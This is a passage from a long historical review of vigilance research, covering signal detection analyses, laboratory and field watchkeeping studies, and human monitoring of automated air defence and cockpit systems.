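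M. E. Moore, who worked with Galanter, used the same method to study why people seemed to need a stronger sugar solution to taste the sugar after a meal than before one. Moore found that eating had changed their readiness to say they tasted sugar, not their ability to taste it.

The theory also gives the best place for the cut-off, if one knows how common signals are and how much each error costs:

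best β = (non-signals ÷ signals) × (cost of a false alarm ÷ cost of a miss).

Half an hour of the Clock Test included 12 signals (double jumps) among about 1,800 movements, or 149 ordinary steps per signal. If a miss and a false alarm were equally bad, the best β would be 149. An observer with a d′ of 3.0 and that β would miss more than half of the signals but make fewer errors in total than an observer with the same d′ and a β of 5, who would raise about 36 false alarms. A β of 5 is sensible only if a miss is about 30 times as bad as a false alarm, and a β of 15 only if it is about ten times as bad.

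Observers who become stricter as they discover how rare signals are may therefore be adjusting sensibly, if they only want to be right as often as possible. For Coastal Command, the adjustment was in the wrong direction, because its pilots could turn aside and look at a doubtful echo. People do not follow the formula closely, and Galanter notes that their choices depart systematically from the best ones.

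### The conflict of 1963

Two papers in 1963 applied the theory to long watches and came to opposite conclusions. Broadbent and Gregory had people look or listen for signals, in noise and in quiet, and concluded that observers became stricter over time about reporting a signal. However, the hit rate did not fall, so their study had no decrement to explain. They tried again in 1965 with a light that flashed every three and a half seconds and was occasionally a little brighter. After each flash, participants pressed one of four buttons to answer "yes" or "no" and show whether they were sure. Broadbent and Gregory reported "no indication whatever of a fall in d′" during a watch in quiet.

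The other paper came from Toronto, where Jane Mackworth, formerly of the Cambridge unit, worked with M. M. Taylor. Their observers watched a smoothly moving clock hand that occasionally paused for a fraction of a second. Sensitivity fell as the watch went on, even when observers knew how the signals were distributed. It also fell in a forced-choice version, where observers had to pick one of the alternatives and so could not withhold a report.

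A smoothly moving hand, like a radar map, is not divided into separate events, so nobody can count the non-signals. This was a weak point in Mackworth and Taylor's calculation. They had made people answer only at the end of each five-second interval and had treated each interval as one item, but the hand's pauses lasted about a fifth of a second, and participants might have been making a fresh decision that often.

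Jane Mackworth, in *Decision Interval and Signal Detectability in a Vigilance Task* (1965), tested how much the assumed decision interval affected d′. Two groups of seven housewives watched the clock on television monitors for an hour, during which the hand paused 180 times, and responded as soon as they noticed a pause. She calculated d′ first by assuming that they made one decision in the length of a pause, and then by assuming one every five seconds, which changed the number of non-signals by a factor of up to thirty. The level of d′ changed a great deal, but its fall over the hour did not. In one group d′ fell by 0.4 on either assumption, and in the other by 0.65 or 0.86, depending on the assumption.

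The clearest figures come from another group in the same paper, who answered only at five-second marks. They detected 70 per cent of the pauses in the first ten minutes and 44 per cent in the last ten. Their false-alarm rate was 1.4 per cent in both periods and varied between 0.8 and 1.9 per cent in between, with no trend. A stricter criterion should have lowered the rate. The housewives' practice run had not given them exaggerated expectations either, since it contained ten signals in about three minutes, compared with nine in the main watch.

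Both sides therefore had good evidence, and their results had to differ because of the tasks they used. Broadbent and Gregory suggested that sensitivity drops only when a task requires difficult sensory adjustments. *The vigilance decrement* argues that this is very unlikely, because Mackworth and Taylor had found the drop at d′ values from 3.0 down to 1.0, and Broadbent and Gregory's own tasks fell in the middle of that range.

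In further experiments with flashes of light, Jane Mackworth found that d′ fell when the flashes came quickly but not when they came slowly. In 1968 she compared a smoothly moving clock with the jumping clock that Norman Mackworth had used in the 1940s, and d′ fell only on the smooth one. The decline in the original Clock Test therefore probably happened more because people withheld reports than because they failed to see the double jumps.

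### The case for a stricter criterion

In 1969 Baddeley and Colquhoun showed people a row of six discs every two seconds and asked them to report when one disc was slightly larger than the rest. A larger disc appeared in 2 to 36 per cent of rows, depending on the group. People given more frequent signals made more hits and more false alarms, a prevalence effect later studied in visual search. Hits and false alarms both tended to fall over the session. The criterion for reporting a signal rose by a small but statistically significant amount, most of all where signals were rare, while sensitivity (d′) did not change. Deese's expectancy theory would predict this if expectation affects people's willingness to report.

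Swets and A. B. Kristofferson reviewed the evidence in 1970 and found more than ten studies without a fall in d′, while many of the studies that did show one had used the Toronto clock. They recommended that experimenters make signals weaker, so that d′ lay between 1 and 2, and aim for false-alarm rates above 2 per cent, because z(F) changes very fast when the false-alarm rate F is near zero. In a half-hour with 1,788 non-signals, the difference between two false alarms and one is a matter of luck, but it changes d′ by about 0.2. With no false alarms, z(F) has no finite value, and the experimenter has to replace the zero with some small number by convention.

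Jerison disagreed. He recalled the psychologist Donald Norman advising experimenters to induce more false alarms so that signal detection theory could be applied. Jerison replied that observers on long watches are notorious for making hardly any, which might mean that the theory was not the right one for vigilance. An experiment that encouraged false alarms could remove the conditions that made the task worth studying. His objection is persuasive for real watches, where the operator may go for hours without seeing anything worth even a tentative report.

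By 1977 Swets had about 30 more applications of signal detection theory to consider, roughly half of them from industry. He concluded that a loss of sensitivity "cannot be taken for granted". Observers consistently became stricter about what they reported as a signal as time passed, and this almost always accounted for some of the decline in detections and frequently for all of it. Where the decline in d′, the measure of sensitivity, was statistically significant, it was about 20 per cent.

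Response times supplied another kind of evidence. If people decide faster the further the evidence lies from their cut-off, a rising cut-off should slow "yes" responses, because the evidence for them now exceeds it by less, and speed up "no" responses, because the evidence for them falls further short. *Decision theory analysis of response latencies in vigilance* reports this pattern in two experiments. It is hard to explain by drowsiness, which should slow both responses.

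Signal detection theory can describe a rising criterion, but it does not explain why the criterion rises during a watch. In 1978 A. Craig, also of the Cambridge unit, suggested that people adjust the number of reports they make to match the number of signals they believe there are, which is known as probability matching. In his account, they report too much at first because they overestimate how common signals are, then cut back as they learn the true rate. He reanalysed 30 published studies and found that the ratio of reports to signals tended to start above one and fall towards it.

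Cutting back in this way can produce a decrement of a realistic size. The observer in the earlier example made 33 reports in an hour, 15 of them hits, when 20 of the 1,800 items were signals. To match the number of signals, the observer must drop 13 reports. If sensitivity stays the same, the stricter cut-off removes about 11 false alarms and two hits. The hit rate falls from 75 per cent to about 64, much like the drop between the first and second half-hours of the Clock Test. The adjustment also stops once reports match signals, because the observer then has no reason to become stricter. Norman Mackworth's theory of extinction included no such stopping point.

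Matching requires some idea of the true number of signals, but an observer without feedback has only their own reports to go by, which include false alarms and omit misses. Someone who misses a few signals may therefore conclude that signals are even rarer than they are, become stricter, and miss more. Craig's account works best for people who have learned the real rate in training. It also does not explain a fall in d′, such as the one on the Toronto clock.

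### Fast events and remembered standards

Raja Parasuraman found a pattern in the conflicting results. With D. R. Davies, and then alone in a 1979 paper, he classified published experiments by four features of the task: whether people watched or listened, whether they monitored one source or several, how fast events came, and what kind of comparison they had to make.

In a *simultaneous* task, the item itself contains everything needed for the decision, as when an observer says which of two lights is dimmer. In a *successive* task, the observer must compare the item with a standard held in memory, for instance to decide whether a light is dimmer than usual. Parasuraman found that sensitivity fell only when a successive task had a high event rate. He and Davies put the boundary for a high rate at 24 events a minute. It made no difference whether people watched or listened, or how many sources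 they monitored.

Parasuraman tested the classification in a hearing experiment. Each of four groups did one of two tasks at one of two rates, 15 or 30 sounds a minute. In the simultaneous task, each event was a short burst of noise, and the signal was a tone hidden in the burst. In the successive task, each event was a tone, and the signal was a slightly louder tone. Signals came about once a minute at the slow rate and twice a minute at the fast rate, so they made up the same share of events at both rates. Participants rated their confidence after every sound, which let Parasuraman derive d′ from an ROC curve instead of a single pair of hit and false-alarm rates.

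Over three 15-minute blocks, hits and false alarms fell in all four groups, so observers appear to have become stricter about what they reported as a signal. Sensitivity fell only in the group that listened for a louder tone at the fast rate.

Sensitivity might have held up in the simultaneous task because people were detecting a tone in noise, rather than because they didn't have to rely on memory. Parasuraman therefore ran a second experiment with pairs of flashing lights. Some participants watched for both lights to dim slightly, which they could judge only from memory. Others watched for one light to become dimmer than the other, or for a small circle to appear in one of the lights. Hits declined in every group, but d′ fell only when people had to remember the normal brightness.

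*The vigilance decrement* leaves open whether memory is what matters. The brain responds less and less to a repeated stimulus, and this habituation may carry over to a signal that closely resembles the non-signals. A slightly louder tone closely resembles the tones before it, while a tone in a burst of noise is easier to tell apart from the bursts before it. The second experiment is some evidence against this explanation, because people's sensitivity to a light that dimmed beside its neighbour did not decline, even though that light also closely resembled the ones before it.

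Fast events and a remembered standard can reduce sensitivity, but they do not always do so. Skinner, Cook and colleagues (2026), in *Criterion shifts, not declines in sensitivity, characterize the vigilance decrement*, showed people a stream of images at about 36 a minute. One in ten stayed on the screen for 2.04 seconds instead of 1.64, and participants had to judge every image short or long against a remembered standard. Over time, c rose but d′ did not change significantly. Because every image required an answer, the experimenters could also count failures to respond, which became more frequent but did not account for the rise in c. The blocks lasted only about five minutes, so the experiment does not rule out a loss of sensitivity in a longer watch.

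An air defence operator who judges from memory whether a track is flying too slowly to be a missile is making a successive comparison. The comparison would be simultaneous if the console displayed the normal range of speeds beside the track. New tracks are unlikely to arrive at 24 a minute on a quiet shift, so under Parasuraman's classification one would expect a stricter criterion more than a loss of sensitivity. Broadbent had concluded in 1971 that detections do not decline when signals stay in view, and a wrongly classified track does stay in view. However, a late detection still counted as a hit in his experiments, while a crew in automatic mode may have only seconds to notice the error.

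### The 1995 meta-analysis

By the early 1990s the usual view, set out in *Vigilance and Target Detection*, was that the decrement often reflected a stricter criterion, and that true perceptual losses occurred only in extremely demanding tasks, with faint signals, fast events or a load on memory. In 1995 Judi See and her colleagues tested this view with a meta-analysis, which statistically combined 42 studies from 1980 to 1992. The studies all reported a measure of sensitivity in adults and together contained 138 separate conditions.

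For each condition, See and her colleagues calculated an effect size:

effect size = (sensitivity in the first period − sensitivity in the last) ÷ √(mean square error for the effect of time).

The divisor measures how much the change over the watch varied from person to person, so an effect size of 1 does not mean that d′ fell by 1. A positive value means sensitivity fell. The great majority of the 138 values were positive, with a mean of 0.73 and a median of 0.55. The mean was higher partly because of a few large values, including one near 5.

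See and her colleagues also distinguished between sensory and cognitive tasks, which Parasuraman had not done. In a sensory task, the signal is a physical change, such as a brighter light. In a cognitive task, the observer has to recognise a symbol, for instance by picking out the zeros in a stream of blurred digits. The effect of event rate depended on both distinctions together. The table gives the effect sizes that their statistical model predicted as the rate rose from five to 60 events a minute.

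| | Sensory signal | Cognitive signal |
|---|---|---|
| **Successive comparison** | Rises from near 0 to about 1.0 | Falls slightly |
| **Simultaneous comparison** | Falls slightly | Rises from near 0 to about 0.5 |

Parasuraman's combination still had the largest predicted loss at high speed. But he had found no losses in simultaneous tasks, whereas See and her colleagues found one in a fast simultaneous task with symbols. They concluded that the decrement involves "a genuine loss in the observer's ability to discriminate" signals in many kinds of task. This result was less reassuring than Parasuraman's for consoles that present tracks as symbols and numbers.

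The conclusion seems to contradict Swets, who in 1977 had found such losses of sensitivity unlikely. Much of the difference may come from different ways of combining the evidence. Swets gave weight to whether each study had found a statistically significant fall in d′, but vigilance experiments were often too small to detect a modest fall reliably. If most of 138 conditions show a fall, the average can be convincing even when many of the individual results are not statistically significant.

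The average, however, describes the tasks that experimenters chose in the 1980s, not watches in general. Parasuraman's work had given them good reason to choose fast and difficult tasks. Several conditions often came from the same study, so they were not fully independent. Critics later argued that much of the measured loss was an artefact of false-alarm rates too low to fall any further. The meta-analysis also did not show that the criterion stays constant. Both sensitivity and the criterion can change during a watch, as they did in Parasuraman's fast successive task.

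### What each diagnosis means for a remedy

An observer who has become too strict can regain the lost detections by demanding less evidence. In the worked example, this would raise hits from 72 per cent back to 84 per cent and return false alarms to 2 per cent. *Beyond detection rate* (2025) lists instructions, rewards and the frequency of signals as ways experimenters have shifted people's criteria. Practice with frequent signals can also help, and according to *Vigilance and Target Detection* the benefit persists even when signals later become rare.

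Supervisors also influence how readily observers report. The Cambridge unit advised that a foreman or a Chief Petty Officer should not treat false reports as "heinous crimes", because some may be unavoidable if the observer is to be fully efficient. If the crew mocks a radar operator for every patch of rough sea he reports, he has more reason to hold back doubtful reports, much as he would if an experimenter raised the penalty for false alarms.

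None of this restores lost sensitivity. If d′ has fallen from 3.0 to 2.6, telling observers to report more freely can bring the hit rate back to 84 per cent, but it also raises the false-alarm rate to 5 per cent. In half an hour at the clock, that would mean about 90 false alarms instead of 36. At an air defence console, the extra false alarms would be operators challenging correct classifications, sometimes while a real missile was approaching. To recover the detections without the extra false alarms, designers have to change the task, for example by making signals stand out more, slowing the flow of events, or displaying the standard next to the item so that observers don't have to remember it.

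## Whether the decline appears in real work, 1957–1992

### Doubts about laboratory watches

Research on the vigilance decrement began with a military problem, but most of the evidence about the decrement's size and causes comes from volunteers who practised briefly and then watched a light or a pointer for an hour or two. Missing a signal had no consequences for them. By 1960 some researchers doubted that such experiments could predict how a trained crew would perform on a real watch.

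E. Elliott objected most directly, arguing that realistic tasks did not produce the usual curve, in which performance falls rapidly and levels off within half an hour. *The Effect of Increased Monitoring Load on Vigilance Performance* (Thackray, Bailey and Touchstone, 1977) summarises his 1960 article as reporting that close simulations of radar or asdic (the British name for sonar) search had never yielded that curve. Performance sometimes deteriorated slowly over a two-hour watch, but more often it did not deteriorate at all. *Experimental Studies of Human Vigilance* (Adams, 1963) cites older evidence of a decline with radar, from American experiments in 1944 in which people watching a simulated radar trace missed more signals as time went on. Elliott could have accepted that result, since he denied only that the decline followed the usual curve.

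A. W. Kibler in 1965, and R. L. Smith and L. F. Lucaccini in 1969, objected to applying results from laboratory experiments to work at modern consoles. The signal in a typical experiment is faint and brief, appears in a known place, and requires only a button press. On a modern console, the signal may be obvious and stay in view for a long time, but it can appear anywhere among many items, and the operator then has to decide what to do about it. The critics argued that nobody had yet shown that operators' performance declines on such consoles.

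Working radar operators also get a great deal of practice, while most experiments test people once or twice, as Teichner (1972) points out in *Predicting Human Performance III*, a report for the US Office of Naval Research. Teichner, who had often been a participant himself, suspected that practice teaches people how to observe but makes them care less about doing so. If he was right, results from a first session could be too high or too low for an experienced operator.

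### Adams's simulated air defence display

Under a US Air Force contract, Jack Adams and his colleagues at the University of Illinois had already begun to test whether the type of display matters. They modelled their displays on semi-automatic systems in general rather than any one console. Their main apparatus simulated an air defence picture. A projector behind a round 22-inch screen showed aircraft symbols moving slowly across a surveillance area 1,000 miles wide. Each symbol carried a three-digit number and the letter G. Occasionally a G changed to an F for 20 seconds, and the participant had to report the change. Sessions lasted three hours.

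The simulation reproduced the layout of an air defence screen, with symbols that stayed on display and signals that appeared in unpredictable places. However, the task did not require an operator's judgement, since noticing a changed letter is much easier than noticing a wrong classification.

The first experiment, in 1960, had 24 people watch six symbols. Signals came on average once a minute in one session and once every five minutes in another. Half of the participants only reported which symbol had changed. The other half also had to decide whether it was above or below the centre line and whether its number was odd or even. Detection stayed at or above 96 per cent in every condition and showed no trend over the three hours, so Adams used response time as the measure. Response times lengthened during the session for people who only reported the change, but not for those who also made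 the decisions.

In 1961 the group tested 60 more people with either six or 36 symbols. Participants took longer to find the changed letter on the crowded screen, but crowding did not increase how much they slowed over time. Again, only those with the simple response slowed significantly. The 1960 experiment is better evidence that decisions help, because it compared the two trends directly. The 1961 analysis tested each group of 15 separately, and finding a significant trend in one small group but not in another does not establish that the groups differ.

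Adams had chosen these conditions to test the arousal hypothesis, which held, on physiological grounds, that people stay alert only while they receive enough stimulation. Input from the senses travels directly to the cortex, but it also passes through the reticular formation, a network in the brain stem that rouses the whole cortex and responds less and less to repeated input. More symbols, more frequent signals and wider head movements should therefore have reduced the decline. None of them did, and neither did having to remember the last number shown on each of four displays. Only having to make decisions made a difference, and Adams still held the hypothesis, but with considerable caution.

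He also tested the same people day after day. Twelve participants did a three-hour session on nine consecutive days and a tenth session after a week off. They slowed within sessions, but not from one day to the next. Another twelve, who watched more than 30 symbols, became faster until about the seventh day, but on most days they still slowed during the session.

Across the programme, average response time never rose by more than two seconds in three hours, and it almost always rose by less than one. Adams concluded that the decline was "probably of little practical consequence for most systems". The number of symbols mattered more than time on watch, since increasing it from six to more than 30 roughly tripled the time people took to detect a signal.

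*Vigilance and Target Detection* describes signal detection in these complex tasks as far from perfect. This contradicts Adams's own figures, which show that his participants detected virtually every signal. The chapter also cites a later study by Montague and colleagues (1965), in which participants may have missed more.

The task made such high scores almost inevitable, because a participant who ignored the screen for 15 seconds could still find the F there and score a hit. Averages can also hide long delays. If nine responses in ten stay the same and the tenth takes ten seconds longer, the average rises by only one second. An operator with five seconds to stop an engagement would be too late the tenth time.

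### Jerison's opposite result

In Harry Jerison's three-display experiment of 1963, the decline began with the first signal instead of after five or ten minutes. This result is hard to reconcile with Adams's conclusion. Yet Adams counted six earlier studies of complex displays, including two that Jerison and his colleagues had published in 1957, and none had found a decline.

Part of the conflict may come from how experimenters divided up the session. Adams averaged his results over blocks of 20 minutes or more. If people deteriorate within the first few signals and then stay poor, the averages will be flat, just as they would be if people had performed well throughout, and the experimenter will report no decline. Adams's participants clearly did perform well throughout, at least when they had 20 seconds to respond.

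The amount of mental work may explain some of the rest. In 1984 Joel Warm and his colleagues found, as Adams had, that giving observers more thinking to do reduced the decline. M. Loeb and his colleagues found in 1987 that this worked only up to a rather low level of demand, beyond which performance got worse and the decline returned. Adams's odd-or-even decisions might have been below that level and Jerison's three displays above it, but no experiment has compared the two tasks on a common scale.

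Training complicates the comparison further. In 1981 Fisk and Schneider gave people several hundred practice trials, until they could pick out certain signals almost without effort. They then detected those signals equally well throughout a vigil, and their performance declined only on tasks that still required deliberate attention. This supports the critics who distrusted experiments on beginners. It may not help air defence operators much, however, because they hardly ever see a wrong classification and so cannot practise on hundreds of them during ordinary work.

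### Slow responses on crowded radar screens

In 1966 W. C. Howell and his colleagues reported a much larger decline on a display of computer symbols. People watched for 100 minutes and pressed a button whenever a symbol appeared or vanished. They slowed in every condition, but most with 32 symbols and few signals, where the average response time rose from eight seconds to 22. The quickest responses stayed as quick as before, while the slowest lengthened from 24 seconds to 46, which suggests that people were having more lapses, or longer ones, rather than becoming generally sluggish. When signals came about two and a half times as often, the effect of the crowded display disappeared.

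Thackray and colleagues examined the disagreement between Howell and Adams using a simulated air traffic control radar. Forty-eight male students watched 4, 8 or 16 aircraft for two hours. The screen displayed each aircraft's identity, altitude and speed beside it. The signal was an altitude reading that changed to 999. The experimenters told the students that this represented a malfunction the computer had failed to detect, which made the task an early laboratory version of supervising automation. There were 20 signals an hour, each displayed for up to a minute.

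The students took an average of 2.5 seconds to respond with 4 aircraft, 3.7 seconds with 8 and 7.6 seconds with 16. Only the group with 16 aircraft slowed significantly during the session, and again the change was in the long delays. Each student's slowest response averaged about 17 seconds in the first half-hour and 23 in the last, while the fastest responses did not change significantly.

Eye closure was not the main cause of the slowing. Electrodes beside the eye showed that some students shut their eyes before responding, more often later in the session, but these closures lasted only 2.4 seconds on average. Heart rate, skin conductance and boredom ratings changed by similar amounts in all three groups, although only one group slowed. The students reported being only slightly bored and reasonably attentive, so asking operators how alert they feel may not reveal such lapses.

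The 48 students missed only one of 1,920 signals, which is almost perfect by the usual score, but they had a minute to detect each one. With a limit of 15 seconds, a typical student watching 16 aircraft would have missed at least one signal in ten even in the first half-hour. The same record can therefore support Adams if one counts all detections, or his opponents if one counts only those made in time.

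Thackray and colleagues could not explain why crowding had worsened the decline in their study and Howell's but not in Adams's. One possibility was that people stop looking when they rarely find a signal, as on a crowded screen with few signals. If so, Adams's participants, who had 36 symbols to watch and only 12 signals an hour, should have declined the most.

Inexperience cannot account for all of the slowing either. On a simulated radar task, professional air traffic controllers found more targets than non-controllers and found them faster, but both groups slowed by a similar amount after 90 minutes.

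### Sonar watches and sentry duty

Sonar operators still had to watch for the faint, brief signals that Adams dismissed as belonging to "an earlier technological era". In *Countering loss of vigilance in sonar watchstanding*, Mackie, Wylie and Smith (1994) describe operators watching for weak or transitory signals that come very rarely, usually without feedback on their performance. This is close to the situation of the wartime radar operator, and the case for applying the results of simple laboratory vigils is strongest here.

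W. P. Colquhoun of the Cambridge applied psychology unit studied people who listened to several sonar outputs at once on a watchkeeping schedule. *Simultaneous Monitoring of a Number of Auditory Sonar Outputs* (Colquhoun, 1977) reports that the declines within sessions were still present after 11 days. They did not follow the time of day or night in any simple way, so ordinary night-time sleepiness is unlikely to be the whole cause. Adams had found similar persistence over ten sessions with visible symbols.

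Sentry duty is a recognisable military task that can be tested with soldiers. Johnson and McMenemy (1989), in *Antihistamines and Sentry Duty*, had 12 soldiers in helmets and battle dress stand in a simulated foxhole for three hours and watch the target scene of a rifle simulator. Man-shaped targets popped up at a simulated 250 metres for six seconds each. When soldiers saw a target, they pressed a key, then picked up a rifle, aimed and fired. Twelve targets appeared every half-hour, at irregular intervals modelled on those of Norman Mackworth's clock test.

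The soldiers took an average of 1.11 seconds to press the key in the first half-hour and 1.26 in the second. The average then rose to 1.32, 1.34, 1.36 and finally 1.49 seconds. Response times rose by about a third over the whole watch, and about 60% of that increase came after the second half-hour. They did not level off after 35 minutes the way detections in simple vigils are supposed to. Marksmanship did not decline. With six seconds available, the soldiers could respond four-tenths of a second later and still hit as many targets.

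The experiment's main purpose was to compare two antihistamines, so each soldier did the watch four times, once with each drug, once with a placebo and once with nothing. The half-hourly times combine all four conditions, including the one with diphenhydramine, a sedative. The drugs did not significantly alter the trend, although 12 soldiers are too few to rule out a modest effect. Three hours on watch slowed the soldiers about as much as diphenhydramine did. They averaged 1.56 seconds over the whole watch after taking it, compared with 1.14 after taking nothing.

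### Predicting detection from published studies

If the laboratory results were reliable, an engineer should have been able to use them to estimate how many signals a watchkeeper would detect after a given time. Teichner tried to make this possible for the simplest case, a single kind of visual signal in a small, known area. He first assumed that none of the differences between experiments mattered and plotted the results of 37 studies on one graph of detection against time. The points showed almost no relationship. Sorting the studies by signal rate, probability or duration, or by event rate, did not produce a usable pattern either.

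He blamed the data because few studies had measured how well people could detect the signals before the watch began, and in those that had, some participants did far better during the watch than in the preliminary test. Many authors had also described their signal rates so unclearly that he could not tell what they had done. None of the studies was really acceptable by his standards, and he wrote that the decline was "more presumed than established".

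Teichner had to estimate each study's starting level, so he used the highest score it reported in the first 30 minutes. He grouped the studies by that score into bands ten percentage points wide and drew a curve through each band by eye. The curves now looked alike, and he smoothed them into a single family. They showed an average loss of about 10 percentage points, with half of it occurring within 15 minutes and nearly all of it within 35. Later reviews cite a 1974 publication by Teichner for almost the same timing, which has become the standard statement of how fast the decrement sets in.

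Using the highest early score as the baseline makes a decline likely to appear even where there is none. Suppose an observer's true detection rate is 75 per cent throughout, but scores for each ten minutes vary by chance between 70 and 80. The highest of the first three scores might be 79. Later scores will average 75, so the observer will seem to have lost four points. Some of Teichner's 10-point decline must come from this choice of baseline.

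The smoothing added to the uncertainty. Studies that started between 30 and 39 per cent had shown no decline, but the final curves gave them one. The curves also reduced the decline in studies that started above 90 per cent. The 15-minute figure is especially weak, because many experimenters had reported only averages over 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Teichner admitted that his starting levels were probably far off. His results support the general view that most of the loss in simple vigils comes early, but a commander could not use them to decide whether to relieve an operator after 15 minutes or 25.

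The average also combines different kinds of task, and losses tended to be larger when observers had to follow a moving pointer or adapt to flashing lights. They were so large with a smoothly sweeping clock hand, of the kind Jane Mackworth used, that Teichner left those studies out of the main curves. He attributed the additional loss to tired eyes and thought that steady signals gave a purer measure of attention. He suspected that real displays were more often the kind that tires the eyes.

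He could find only two usable sets of data from simulated radar, and neither showed a decline. In one of them, however, observers detected only between 30 and 39 per cent of signals at the start, so looking only for a decline would not have revealed their poor performance.

### Rare signals and unrecorded misses

Defenders of the laboratory work could reply that real watches are probably harder than experiments, because their signals are rarer. According to Grier (2003), signals typically make up 2 to 5 per cent of events in laboratory research and may be rarer in real work. *Vigilance* (See, 2014), a review for a US nuclear weapons laboratory, notes that sentries may stand six-hour watches for weeks without detecting anything significant. By contrast, Johnson and McMenemy's soldiers saw 72 targets in three hours.

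Rarer signals probably lower overall detection, as they do in simple vigils, but their effect on the rate of decline is less certain. Howell found much more slowing with fewer signals on a crowded display, whereas Adams found no significant difference between one signal a minute and one every five minutes. Neither tested a rate close to one signal a month, and no practical experiment could, because each participant would contribute almost no data.

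The critics' evidence from real work is also weak. Nobody records the echoes that a ship's radar operator misses, so the lack of reported declines on such watches is poor evidence that operators' detection does not decline.

In a 1995 Canadian study, Ross Pigeau and his colleagues worked with operators at NORAD, the joint US and Canadian air defence command, whose job was to identify aircraft entering Canadian airspace. According to See, the researchers added simulated tracks to the live air picture. These looked exactly like real ones, so the operators were doing their normal work while the researchers knew how many tracks there were to find. Overall, performance did not decline with time on task, but it did on the shift from midnight to seven in the morning.

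See, who also led the 1995 meta-analysis, regards this as entirely consistent with simpler laboratory studies. That reading is generous, because laboratory vigils typically produce a decline in rested people in the middle of the day, while the NORAD operators showed one only on the night shift, when lost sleep may have contributed. The result supports Elliott and Kibler at least as much as it supports their opponents.

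The critics were right that percentages from clock tests cannot be applied to air defence screens. Where symbols are clear and stay in view, people can detect nearly all of the signals for hours. But students, soldiers and professional controllers all still became slower the longer they watched, and on crowded radar displays the added delay came mainly from a minority of very slow responses. How much the delay matters depends on how much time there is to respond. A controller who takes 20 seconds to notice a wrong altitude may still have time to correct it, but a Patriot operator in automatic mode may not have time to act after a similar delay.

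## From watching for signals to watching automation, 1980–2000

### The computer's mistakes as signals

By 1980 computers were doing much of the work that earlier watchkeepers had done. US air defence units had a command system, the AN/TSQ-73 Missile Minder, whose computer recommended which missile unit should engage which threat. Hawley and colleagues write that operators could also let the system generate the commands for an air battle automatically. Patriot, which followed in the early 1980s, built similar logic into the weapon.

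The person at such a console now watches for the computer's mistakes, which are rarer than the original signals. If 20 signals occur each hour and the computer handles 95 per cent of them correctly, the person has one mistake an hour to find. At 99.5 per cent, the person has one every ten hours. People tend to detect a smaller share of signals when signals are rarer, so improving the computer may make the person more likely to miss each remaining mistake.

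The decline is also hard to see in the results. If the computer handles a share r of the signals and the person catches a share h of the rest, the share they detect together is

r + (1 − r)h.

With r at 95 per cent, the total is about 99 per cent if the supervisor catches three-quarters of the computer's errors, and about 96 per cent if the supervisor catches only a quarter. A manager who looked only at the total would hardly notice the difference until the computer stopped working altogether, when the total would fall to h, which is 75 per cent in the first case and 25 per cent in the second.

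The computer's mistakes also have no fixed appearance. A double jump of Norman Mackworth's clock hand looked the same every time, and the students who watched a simulated radar for Thackray and his colleagues knew that a malfunction would appear as the number 999. A real computer can overlook an object, report one that is not there, or mislabel one, and the screen may look normal in each case.

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that designers had given the human monitor an impossible task. She began with Mackworth's results. If people cannot watch for more than about half an hour a source on which little happens, an automatic alarm has to monitor it instead. Someone must then notice when the alarm fails, but operators will not check it properly if it has worked acceptably for a long time. Keeping a log does not solve this, because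 people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Even attentive operators cannot check the computer's decisions as it makes them, since it works faster and takes more factors into account than they can. They can only judge whether a decision seems acceptable. But if designers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough, it is unclear why anyone should prefer the operator's judgement when the two disagree.

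Bainbridge overstated the half-hour limit. Mackworth's participants still detected 72 per cent of the signals at the end of two hours, and the performance of Adams's participants declined little or not at all over several hours. Her point about checking a faster and better-informed computer does not depend on fatigue, so it applies from the first minute of a watch. It is most persuasive when the operator has only the information the computer has already used. An air defence operator may have information the computer lacks, for instance that a friendly aircraft is due back along a certain route, and can then catch an error that the computer could not.

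Bainbridge also warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the fault is too large to control. She wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She cited a 1980 paper by Earl Wiener and Renwick Curry on the difficulty of monitoring systems that deteriorate gradually. Wiener had run vigilance experiments before he studied automated cockpits, where pilots increasingly had to monitor equipment that flew the aircraft.

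Aviation already had a word, complacency, for pilots' failure to do this. The coding manual of NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which classifies incident reports, defined it as self-satisfaction that may lead to "non-vigilance based on an unjustified assumption of satisfactory system state". In the title of a 1981 paper, Wiener asked whether the term was useful for air safety. A passage from the paper, reproduced in *Complacency*, an article by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, attributes complacency to "the very things that should prevent accidents", including experience and training. Wiener had good reason to question the term. If a system has worked for years, an investigator may judge the pilot's trust in it unjustified only because an accident followed, and then use that trust to explain the accident. Researchers needed a way to measure complacency that did not depend on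 an accident having happened.

### Constant and variable reliability

Raja Parasuraman, who had earlier classified vigilance tasks by event rate and memory load, looked for such a measure with colleagues at the Catholic University of America. Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues described the main experiment in a report for the US Navy, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (1992). Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh then published the research, with a second experiment, in a journal article, *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (1993).

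In the main experiment, 24 adults did three tasks at once on a computer flight simulation. They used a joystick to keep a drifting target in the centre of a window, switched pumps on and off to keep two fuel tanks at the right level, and watched four meters whose pointers fluctuated around the middle of the scale. Sixteen times every ten minutes, one pointer shifted away from the middle to represent a malfunction.

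Normally the automation detected the fault, turned on a red light and corrected the fault within four seconds. When the automation failed, a green "OK" light stayed on. The participant then had ten seconds to notice the displaced pointer and press the correct key, after which the fault disappeared.

Participants first practised all three tasks by hand for ten minutes, with instructions to give them equal attention. The experimenters then told them that the meters would be automated and that they should concentrate on the joystick and the fuel. Because the automation was not completely reliable, participants were also told to catch whatever it missed.

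For some participants, the automation's reliability stayed constant. Half of them had automation that caught 14 of the 16 malfunctions in every ten-minute block (87.5 per cent), leaving two for the participant to find. The other half had automation that caught nine (56.25 per cent), leaving seven. For the remaining participants, reliability alternated between these two levels from one block to the next. The constant and variable groups therefore had the same number of malfunctions to find on average, and differed only in whether reliability changed between blocks.

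Parasuraman and his colleagues expected consistency to matter because of the psychologist Ellen Langer's work on mindlessness. Langer had proposed that people form a fixed view of a device when they first encounter it, and hold that view more firmly if the device keeps behaving the same way. By this reasoning, people whose automation kept changing should stay more open-minded about it and so watch it more carefully.

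The results matched this prediction. The two groups did not differ significantly in the first ten minutes, but the variable group detected significantly more failures in every block after that. Its detection rate passed 80 per cent after the fourth block, while the constant group's remained low. Both groups had detected malfunctions well when they controlled everything by hand, so the constant group was not simply less able. The constant group was also no faster to respond to the failures it did detect.

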